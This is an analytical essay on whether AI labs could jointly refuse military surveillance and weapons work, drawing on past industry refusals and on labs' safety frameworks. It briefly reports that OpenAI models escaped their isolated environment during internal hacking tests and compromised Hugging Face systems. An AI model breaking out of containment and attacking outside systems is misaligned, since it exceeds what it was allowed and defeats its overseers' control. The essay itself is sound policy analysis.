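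Some states changed their execution method instead. Alabama first executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and Louisiana followed in 2025. Airgas, a large gas company, had said in 2019 that supplying nitrogen for executions was against its values. Death Penalty Focus' *Three major nitrogen gas manufacturers will not allow their products to be used in U.S. executions* reports that two others, Matheson and Air Products, had taken the same position by 2024. A judge has since blocked Alabama from using the gas, PBS reported. South Carolina carried out the country's first firing-squad execution in 15 years in 2025, and Idaho made the firing squad its default method from July 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Rifles are so easy to buy that no refusal by suppliers could stop this.

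Executions continued, with 25 in the United States in 2024, the tenth year in a row below 30, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024). The number rose to 47 in 2025, and Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) attributes nearly all of the increase to Florida. Florida still uses three drugs, beginning with etomidate, an anaesthetic whose discoverer, Janssen, has condemned its use in executions. The long national decline began before most of the refusals, with executions falling from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010.

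The federal government used pentobarbital for 13 executions in 2020 and 2021, stopped using it under President Biden and authorised it again in 2026, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). The Trump administration also revived the firing squad as a federal method that year, Fortune (2026) reported.

The refusal had its clearest effect in Ohio. Drug companies threatened to stop selling the state any medicines if they found that it had diverted some to executions. Governor Mike DeWine halted executions in 2020 because officials could not find drugs, and the state had carried out none by the end of 2025. The companies could make this threat because Ohio needed their medicines for other people. An AI lab that supplies a government's hospitals and tax offices could put similar pressure on that government's army by threatening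 to cut them off, but this would bring the lab much closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to.

### Synthetic DNA

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Three years later five companies that made DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) put their combined share of the market at 80%. Each company agreed to compare the full sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens and to check who the customer was, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

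The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). But its market share was still about 80%, according to later estimates from IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* and from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. These figures are rough, but new outsiders seem to have entered the market about as fast as the consortium recruited members.

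With the consortium's 80% share, someone who orders a dangerous sequence from a randomly chosen supplier has about a four-in-five chance of reaching a company that screens, but someone who reads the consortium's public membership list can avoid all its members. Screening therefore catches careless and ignorant buyers and forces determined ones to use smaller suppliers, which may be slower or worse.

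Some members may also screen poorly. A company has to demonstrate its screening when it joins, but the consortium does not require it to pass another test later. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including consortium members, shipped the fragments. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. By then the software's makers had issued patches that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins.

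The American government mostly followed the industry. The health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy. *Competitive Compliance*, a February 2026 paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still described screening as voluntary.

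The consortium has lasted 17 years even though screening takes staff time and outsiders can undercut members by skipping it. Almost every order is harmless, so members turn away very little business, and no company wants to be the one that sold a terrorist a virus. The consortium's refusal is therefore more like cutting off a customer who copies a lab's model than turning down a surveillance contract.

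### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies said within four days of each other that they would not sell facial recognition to the police. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed its use, and Congress had not passed such a law five years later.

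The companies that withdrew gave up very little. Rekognition's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had been paying Amazon about $7 a month. The companies that did not join the withdrawal were specialists that got much of their business from governments, such as NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Clearview AI, a New York startup that had collected billions of faces from websites. Clearview's chief executive responded to the withdrawals by stressing that his company was staying.

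The police also lost little in quality. NEC and Idemia had been among the leaders in the US government's accuracy tests, so a rival's product would probably have done as well. Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, agreed a $3.75 million contract with the company.

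Two of the three refusals have also proved narrower than they sounded. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose facial recognition. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon replied that its suspension covered the comparison of faces in criminal investigations and that the software had many other functions. Both answers may be accurate, but few people who read the 2020 announcements would have expected these distinctions.

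These refusals did not stop the use, but they may have helped its opponents. Boston banned city officials from using facial recognition two weeks after the announcements, and Portland, Oregon, followed in September. The companies' contribution is hard to judge, because San Francisco had passed its ban a year earlier and the protests were putting pressure on both the companies and the councils.

### Armed robots

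In October 2022, six robot makers published an open letter promising not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company whose robot dogs were much cheaper than Boston Dynamics'. The signatories promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and said they did not object to the weapons that governments already used.

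Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to armed forces, did not sign the letter. A year earlier it had displayed one carrying a rifle at a US Army trade show. The American military has since tested armed versions of Ghost's robots, and in December 2023 the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 agreed to buy 60% of the company for $240 million. By 2025 Foundation, a newer American startup, was promoting humanoid robots for military work. The signatories gave up some possible business, but armies that wanted an armed robot could buy one elsewhere.

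Public footage has been the main way of spotting possible breaches. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers took rifle-carrying robot dogs to an exercise in Cambodia, and observers thought the machines looked like Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the Chinese military. The same year, the American company Throwflame began selling a flamethrower mounted on a robot dog that also resembled a Unitree model. Neither example proves that Unitree broke its promise, because anyone can buy one of its robots and attach a weapon to it, which also limits how much the promise can prevent.

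Governments have paid more attention to Unitree's nationality than to its pledge. In May 2025 the leaders of the US House committee on China asked several agencies to investigate the company's ties to the Chinese military. If American labs asked a Chinese lab to join a refusal, each side would likewise doubt that the other's government would let it comply.

### Alliances that closed under pressure

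The drug makers and technology companies acted separately, and the robot makers had only a letter. Insurers, banks and advertisers set up standing organisations, all three of which have closed.

Eight large insurers and reinsurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021 with United Nations backing. Members promised to cut the emissions connected with the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050, and about 30 companies eventually joined. Munich Re left at the end of March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general sent the members questions about possible antitrust violations. More than half of the members had left within weeks, and in April 2024 a discussion forum replaced the alliance.

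The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Its members had to set targets for the emissions they financed, but they did not have to refuse any particular customer. Membership put some banks' business with Texas at risk, because a 2021 state law kept companies that Texas considered to be boycotting the oil industry out of many public contracts. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, as Trump was preparing to return to office. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the climate target. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer, and the alliance shut down in October.

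A coalition of environmental groups counted $869 billion of fossil-fuel financing by the world's 65 largest banks in 2024, $162 billion more than the year before, even though most of the large members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance were still in it for nearly all of that year.

The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. Its more than 100 member companies used shared definitions of harmful content to decide where not to advertise. On 6 August 2024 Elon Musk's social network X sued the federation and several members, alleging an illegal boycott. Two days later the federation closed GARM, saying the allegations were false but that defending itself had drained the small non-profit's resources. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it did not agree with others to withhold advertising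 from publishers because of their politics.

GARM's closure did not oblige any advertiser to return to X, and the insurers that left their alliance could keep their own rules on coal, as several did. Each alliance's shared body was the easiest part to attack because it had minutes, a list of members and too little money for a long lawsuit. No member of the three alliances left to undercut the others, as a price-fixer would; membership had become more trouble than it was worth. Some of the banks may also have been glad of an excuse to leave, since oil and gas clients were profitable and climate promises had become unpopular in Washington.

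### A code without penalties

It is hard to tell whether members of these groups behaved differently from other companies, because nobody collected comparable data on both, except in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

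The programme is a promise to behave better rather than a refusal, but a joint refusal would have to rely on much the same arrangements. Members accepted more than 100 management practices, set their own targets and assessed themselves once a year. Each member's chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody checked it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

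In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

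Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to be members, which fits the suspicion that heavy polluters join such programmes to deflect criticism.

Responsible Care members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. Total emissions showed the same pattern. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined. When they compared each company only with its own record, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this test is weak. They also warn that members may have reported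 their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner.

A later study using a different method reached a harsher conclusion about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the kinds of company that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year during that period.

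The same researchers found that the programme did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that members also benefited because an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the programme began.

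An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the damage from routine pollution falls on people living nearby. A code without penalties seems to have worked where members would gain by following it anyway and mainly needed advice. If so, that is discouraging for a red line on surveillance, because such a line protects people who are not the lab's customers or staff.

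In 2005 the association began requiring members to hire outside certifiers. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in their main comparison either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). An auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution plan even if the plan requires little. Certifying that a lab has a policy on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness.

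King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He and Lenox had pointed to American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry's operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut. The operators were few and competed little on price, and the regulator wanted the same thing as the institute. AI labs refusing the Pentagon would have only one of these advantages, their small number.

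### Cases that were not picked at random

These eight cases can't show how likely a joint refusal is to last. They are famous because they involved well-known companies or ended in a public quarrel. They don't include refusals that companies discussed and dropped, or quiet ones that nobody has challenged. The cases are also not fully independent, since the same Republican officials and the same change of administration affected the insurers, the banks and the advertisers. And eight cases that differ in cost, membership, law and politics are too few to separate the effect of any one factor.

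Earlier industry refusals are useful mainly for refuting general claims. The refusal to supply execution drugs shows that a refusal by every approved supplier is not always enough, because a determined state found unapproved suppliers and other methods. Both that refusal and the DNA consortium's have lasted more than a few years, so companies can sustain a refusal for that long. No known attacker has used synthetic DNA to cause an epidemic, but this doesn't show that the consortium's screening worked, because perhaps nobody would have done so without it.

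As far as the public record shows, none of the eight refusals fell apart because a member openly sold the refused thing to take business from the others. Instead, outsiders supplied what the members would not, or the state made membership burdensome. This resembles the cartel histories, in which secret cheating ended fewer than a tenth of agreements. But the companies usually had little to gain by defecting, whereas the Pentagon was offering each lab up to $200 million and a place on its classified networks. None of the eight refusals tested members with a reward of that size for what they had refused.

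| Case | Who joined | Cost of refusing | Who stayed out | How breaches came to light | What the state did | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution drugs, from about 2011 | All 25 approved makers by 2016, separately | Almost nothing | Small pharmacies, illegal importers | Lawsuits, journalists, a badly redacted invoice | Hid suppliers, paid far more, changed methods | Delayed in some states; 47 executions in 2025 |
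| DNA screening, 2009 | Five firms, then 23, with about 80% of the market | Staff time, few lost orders | About a fifth of the market | Researchers' test orders | Issued voluntary guidance | Harder for careless buyers; determined ones can go elsewhere |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, separately | Very little | NEC, Idemia, Clearview | Journalists, a federal inventory | Some cities banned it; Congress passed no law | Continued with other suppliers |
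| Armed robots, 2022 | Six makers | Some possible military sales | Ghost Robotics, later Foundation | Public footage | Tested armed robots; US lawmakers questioned Unitree | Continued with other suppliers |
| Net-zero insurance, 2021–24 | About 30 insurers | Legal risk, some premiums | Most other insurers | Members' own reports | 23 attorneys general demanded answers | Alliance closed; some members kept their own coal rules |
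| Net-zero banking, 2021–25 | More than 140 banks | Political risk, loss of some state business | Banks with no climate target | Published financing totals | Texas penalised boycotts of oil companies | Fossil-fuel financing rose in 2024 |
| GARM, 2019–24 | More than 100 companies | Legal bills | Other advertisers | No common check on members' spending | The FTC restricted a large advertising group in 2025 | Alliance closed; each advertiser decides alone |
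| Responsible Care, 1989 | About 130 chemical firms in 1990, 160 by 1996 | Management time | Most smaller firms | Emissions reports required by law | Collected the data, left the code to the industry | Pollution fell no faster among members; accidents fell |

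## Promises that lapse when a rival moves

Microsoft said in 2020 that it would withhold facial recognition from American police departments until Congress passed a suitable law. AI labs have also made conditional promises, but several of these depend on what a rival lab does.

### "While you refuse" and "if you relax"

A lab can promise to refuse a use for as long as its rivals refuse it. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each promise to turn down the ministry's contract, worth 200, while the other two do, and to bid as soon as either of them bids. Take the low-cost case, in which a signer loses 30 in reputation and any sale costs every lab 60. Without the promises, Cedar could sign alone and gain 110. With them, Cedar expects the other two to bid if it does, so it would get a third of the contract and lose about 23 overall, compared with 0 if it refuses.

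The promises therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. They work only if Alder and Birch find out in time to bid and Cedar believes they would bid.

A lab can also set a standard for itself and reserve the right to lower it if a rival's is lower. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all have safeguards that score 80 out of 100. Alder may relax its safeguards if Dogwood's are weaker, Birch may if Alder's are, and Cedar may if Birch's are, but each must stay slightly stricter than the lab it is responding to. Dogwood, which has promised nothing, then releases a powerful model with safeguards that score 20. Alder drops to 21, Birch to 22 and Cedar to 23. No lab has broken a promise, even though Cedar lowered its safeguards because of a company its policy never mentioned.

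In the first example, Cedar would have to share the contract with the labs it had released from their promises, so the lapse hurts Cedar. In the second, the lapse mostly hurts the public. Dogwood loses some of its advantage as the others speed up, but they had not promised it anything.

Labs have a legal reason to prefer the weaker kind of promise, in which a lab reserves the right to relax its own restrictions, because the lab has not exchanged promises with its rivals.

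### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which model abilities the company considers dangerous in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research, and which safeguards they require. If another lab develops or releases a model with such abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

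That last condition is the rule in the chain above, and on its own it would let safeguards fall almost to the level of the least careful lab. The condition on overall risk could stop the fall sooner. If Dogwood has a few thousand users and Alder has hundreds of millions, Alder would add a great deal of risk by relaxing its safeguards, even though Dogwood relaxed first.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

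Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate clause for rivals, but the company considers them whenever it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few protections, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". It may also accept weaker security against theft than it recommends, for example if other companies give similar models the same level of security.

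Google DeepMind does not promise to stay stricter than its rivals or to announce that it has relaxed its standards because of them. Under its rule, all three labs in the chain could fall to 20. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 version as an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

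### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic used to promise more than either company. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

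Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. It now separates the safeguards it plans regardless of what rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

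Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected its rivals not to hold back, rather than in response to anything specific one of them had done. In the chain, that would be like Alder relaxing before Dogwood had released anything.

The new policy also has three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning they could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

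| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
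| Strong evidence that one has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors is close to "I refuse while you refuse", and it could support cooperation. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive lab is enough to prevent the commitment from taking effect. If Anthropic were 80% sure of each of four rivals, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it would be only 41% sure of all four. Anthropic's risk reports, which outside experts are to review, would help a rival that wanted to make the same promise.

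The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead is easier to trigger, but it lapses as soon as a rival catches up. A lab with a six-month lead could delay for nearly six months. By contrast, under the commitment on better safeguards, one lab's cheap improvement spreads to the others.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any lab is free to do so, so a rival can't rely on the statement as a commitment to pause.

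The rewrite made Anthropic's pledge to pause depend on its rivals. Two days later, Amodei held to the company's red lines and refused the Pentagon's terms, even though other labs were willing to accept them.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

An unconditional promise can also lapse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

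Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, the same day it published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

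Other labs had already moved in the same direction as Google. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering them Claude through Palantir, a defence software company. Google gave competition between countries as its reason, not another lab's policy, and each company also had its own reasons for wanting the work, so these changes may not have been responses to rivals, even though their order suggests it.

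Google never said what would end its promise, so no rival could have preserved it by holding back. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect because it specifies which conduct by other labs would release OpenAI from its promise, and it requires OpenAI to admit when it has relaxed that promise. But OpenAI could still rewrite the clause, as Anthropic rewrote its pledge.

### How well labs kept their earlier commitments

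In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024.

In August 2025 a team led by Jennifer Wang used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

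These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it could score zero. Companies can also earn credit by describing their own conduct favourably. OpenAI (2025), for instance, published an update on its voluntary commitments before that year's summit in Paris. But disclosure matters nearly as much as conduct to rivals deciding whether to trust one another, because they can't rely on conduct they can't see.

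At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final framework in August 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies as of when Anthropic's May 2025 policy was still current.

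In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether the companies followed them.

Both sets of scores are out of date because they predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. Anthropic's new version is hard to reconcile with the commitments companies made in Seoul, which made no exception for a rival carrying on. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds.

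OpenAI faced a more direct test in the summer of 2026. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models broke out of their isolated environment during internal hacking tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

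OpenAI then announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

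The pause is evidence that a lab will sometimes keep an expensive promise. But it was only partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued under new security controls. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and in August it was still promising to do so. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

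### Whether a lone safe lab protects anyone

The argument for letting a promise lapse when a rival moves is that a careful lab that falls behind can't protect anybody. One Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Whether a careful lab should stay in the race with a careless rival depends on how much its presence reduces the rival's risk. Suppose Dogwood is careless and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while Alder is careful and has a 1% chance. If Alder drops out, the total risk is 5%. If Alder stays and its safety research cuts Dogwood's risk to 3%, the total is about 4%, so staying is better. If its research only cuts Dogwood's risk to 4.5%, the total is about 5.5%, so Alder should stop. Alder will find it hard to judge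 this fairly, since it also earns money by staying.

The argument that a rival has already created the risk is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless supplier, so three more may add little. The risk of an accident grows with each careless lab. If, as before, a careless lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one 1%, the chance of at least one disaster is about 8% with one careless lab and three careful ones, and about 19% if all four are careless. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference, because it mentions rivals' weak protections when judging the release of models that people might misuse, but not of models that might act dangerously on their own. OpenAI's clause covers both, so its condition on overall risk has to prevent the company from relaxing its protections against accidents just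 because a rival has.

Critics object that under a lapse clause, rivals know they can defect without being punished. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the defector limits the harm to the public, but also lets the defector keep part of its advantage. Anthropic's change may have weakened other labs' promises too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

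Some of the anger came from uncertainty about what the labs had promised. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, readers argued over whether earlier pledges of this kind had ever required a lab to pause alone. One commenter thought it would be strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as containing an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not delay. Stating the exception in a published clause has the advantage of avoiding that argument.

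OpenAI's pause weakens the claim that no lab can risk stopping alone, at least for pauses of a few weeks. In October, the company wrote that for longer slowdowns it wants collective action among labs combined with government measures.

A lapse clause would be much more damaging in a red line than in a safety framework. If Anthropic had reserved the right to drop its two bans once a competitor agreed to work without them, Hegseth could have told Amodei in February that xAI had met the condition.

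## Ways to make a refusal hold without a cartel

Whether a lab signs a contract for a use it has refused depends on how much it would gain or lose, how soon others would find out, and how many other suppliers could do the work. Staff, customers, buyers and legislators can change these factors without any lab making a promise to a rival, and a lab can change some of them alone.

### Staff

Employees can deter a lab from signing a contract for the refused use, because labs compete largely through the researchers they can hire and keep. Their best-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how thousands of staff signed a petition in 2018 and several resigned. Google's leaders held out at first, then decided not to renew the contract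 and were wary of defence work afterwards.

The revolt changed what Google did, but the Pentagon carried on without the company. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of the project, in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. In 2026 they reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven.

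The 2026 protests achieved less. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to hold Anthropic's two red lines. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar appeals, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

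OpenAI signed its agreement anyway, and at least one senior employee, hardware and robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski, left over it. Google agreed to its classified contract in April, although nearly 600 of its staff had signed a letter against it. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, and Google was telling staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the difference from 2018. Layoffs have made people more cautious. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so staff find it harder to organise. Management never clearly told them that it was negotiating with the Pentagon, and some did not know that the contract or the letter existed. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

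That last excuse is the most worrying for a joint refusal. OpenAI signed hours after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, and OpenAI faced a boycott. Google signed two months later and attracted much less criticism, even from its own staff. One Google researcher thought the company hoped people had moved on.

In the low-cost case of the four-lab example, with a yearly contract, a lab that signs loses 30 in reputation and the critical discount factor is 0.73. If staff and customers doubled that loss to 60 for every signer, the factor would fall to 0.53, making the refusal much easier to sustain. But if they imposed the 60 on only the first signer and forgave the rest, it would rise to 0.89. Labs hold back partly because they fear what happens once everybody has signed, and forgiving later signers makes that outcome less bad for them. Protesters who want refusals to last should therefore keep criticizing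 labs that sign after the first.

A letter signed by staff at rival labs is legally safer than a joint statement by their chief executives, because employees who sign in a personal capacity don't commit their companies to anything.

### Customers

Customers can also punish a lab that signs and reward one that refuses. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In early March the campaign claimed on its website that more than 1.5 million people had joined. It later claimed that four million had taken action, a total that Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* traces to website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. Someone who signed, shared the page and deleted the app could be counted three times.

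Firms that track apps provide better evidence. Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% on 28 February, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The article compares this with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", which is presumably the usual day-to-day change in uninstalls, since an app that lost 9% of its users every day would be nearly empty within two months. A rise of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls, but we can't tell how many people that was without knowing the usual number.

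Downloads moved in the same direction. According to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*, ChatGPT's American downloads rose by 14% on the Friday, then fell by 13% on the Saturday after the deal. Claude's rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. The analytics firm Appfigures found that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time that Saturday.

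The reaction was real, but these figures cover only a few days and measure app activity rather than revenue. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million. At $20 a month, about 833,000 subscribers would have to stay away for a full year to offset that amount. That is more than half of the 1.5 million people QuitGPT claimed, so the boycott could have cost OpenAI as much as the contract brought in only if most of them were paying customers. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and losing a free user saves OpenAI some computing.

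The boycott's clearest result may be a change to the contract. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened the terms, and the sentence on commercially purchased data was added within days. OpenAI's staff were also pressing the company then, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to customers. Neither group got OpenAI to give up the contract.

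OpenAI had published part of its contract, which gave customers something to react to. They would have much less to react to if a lab signed a classified agreement and said nothing about it.

### The same contract for every lab

Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. A common contract could remove most of the gain from defecting, though the request may sound self-serving because it would have made OpenAI's wording the industry standard.

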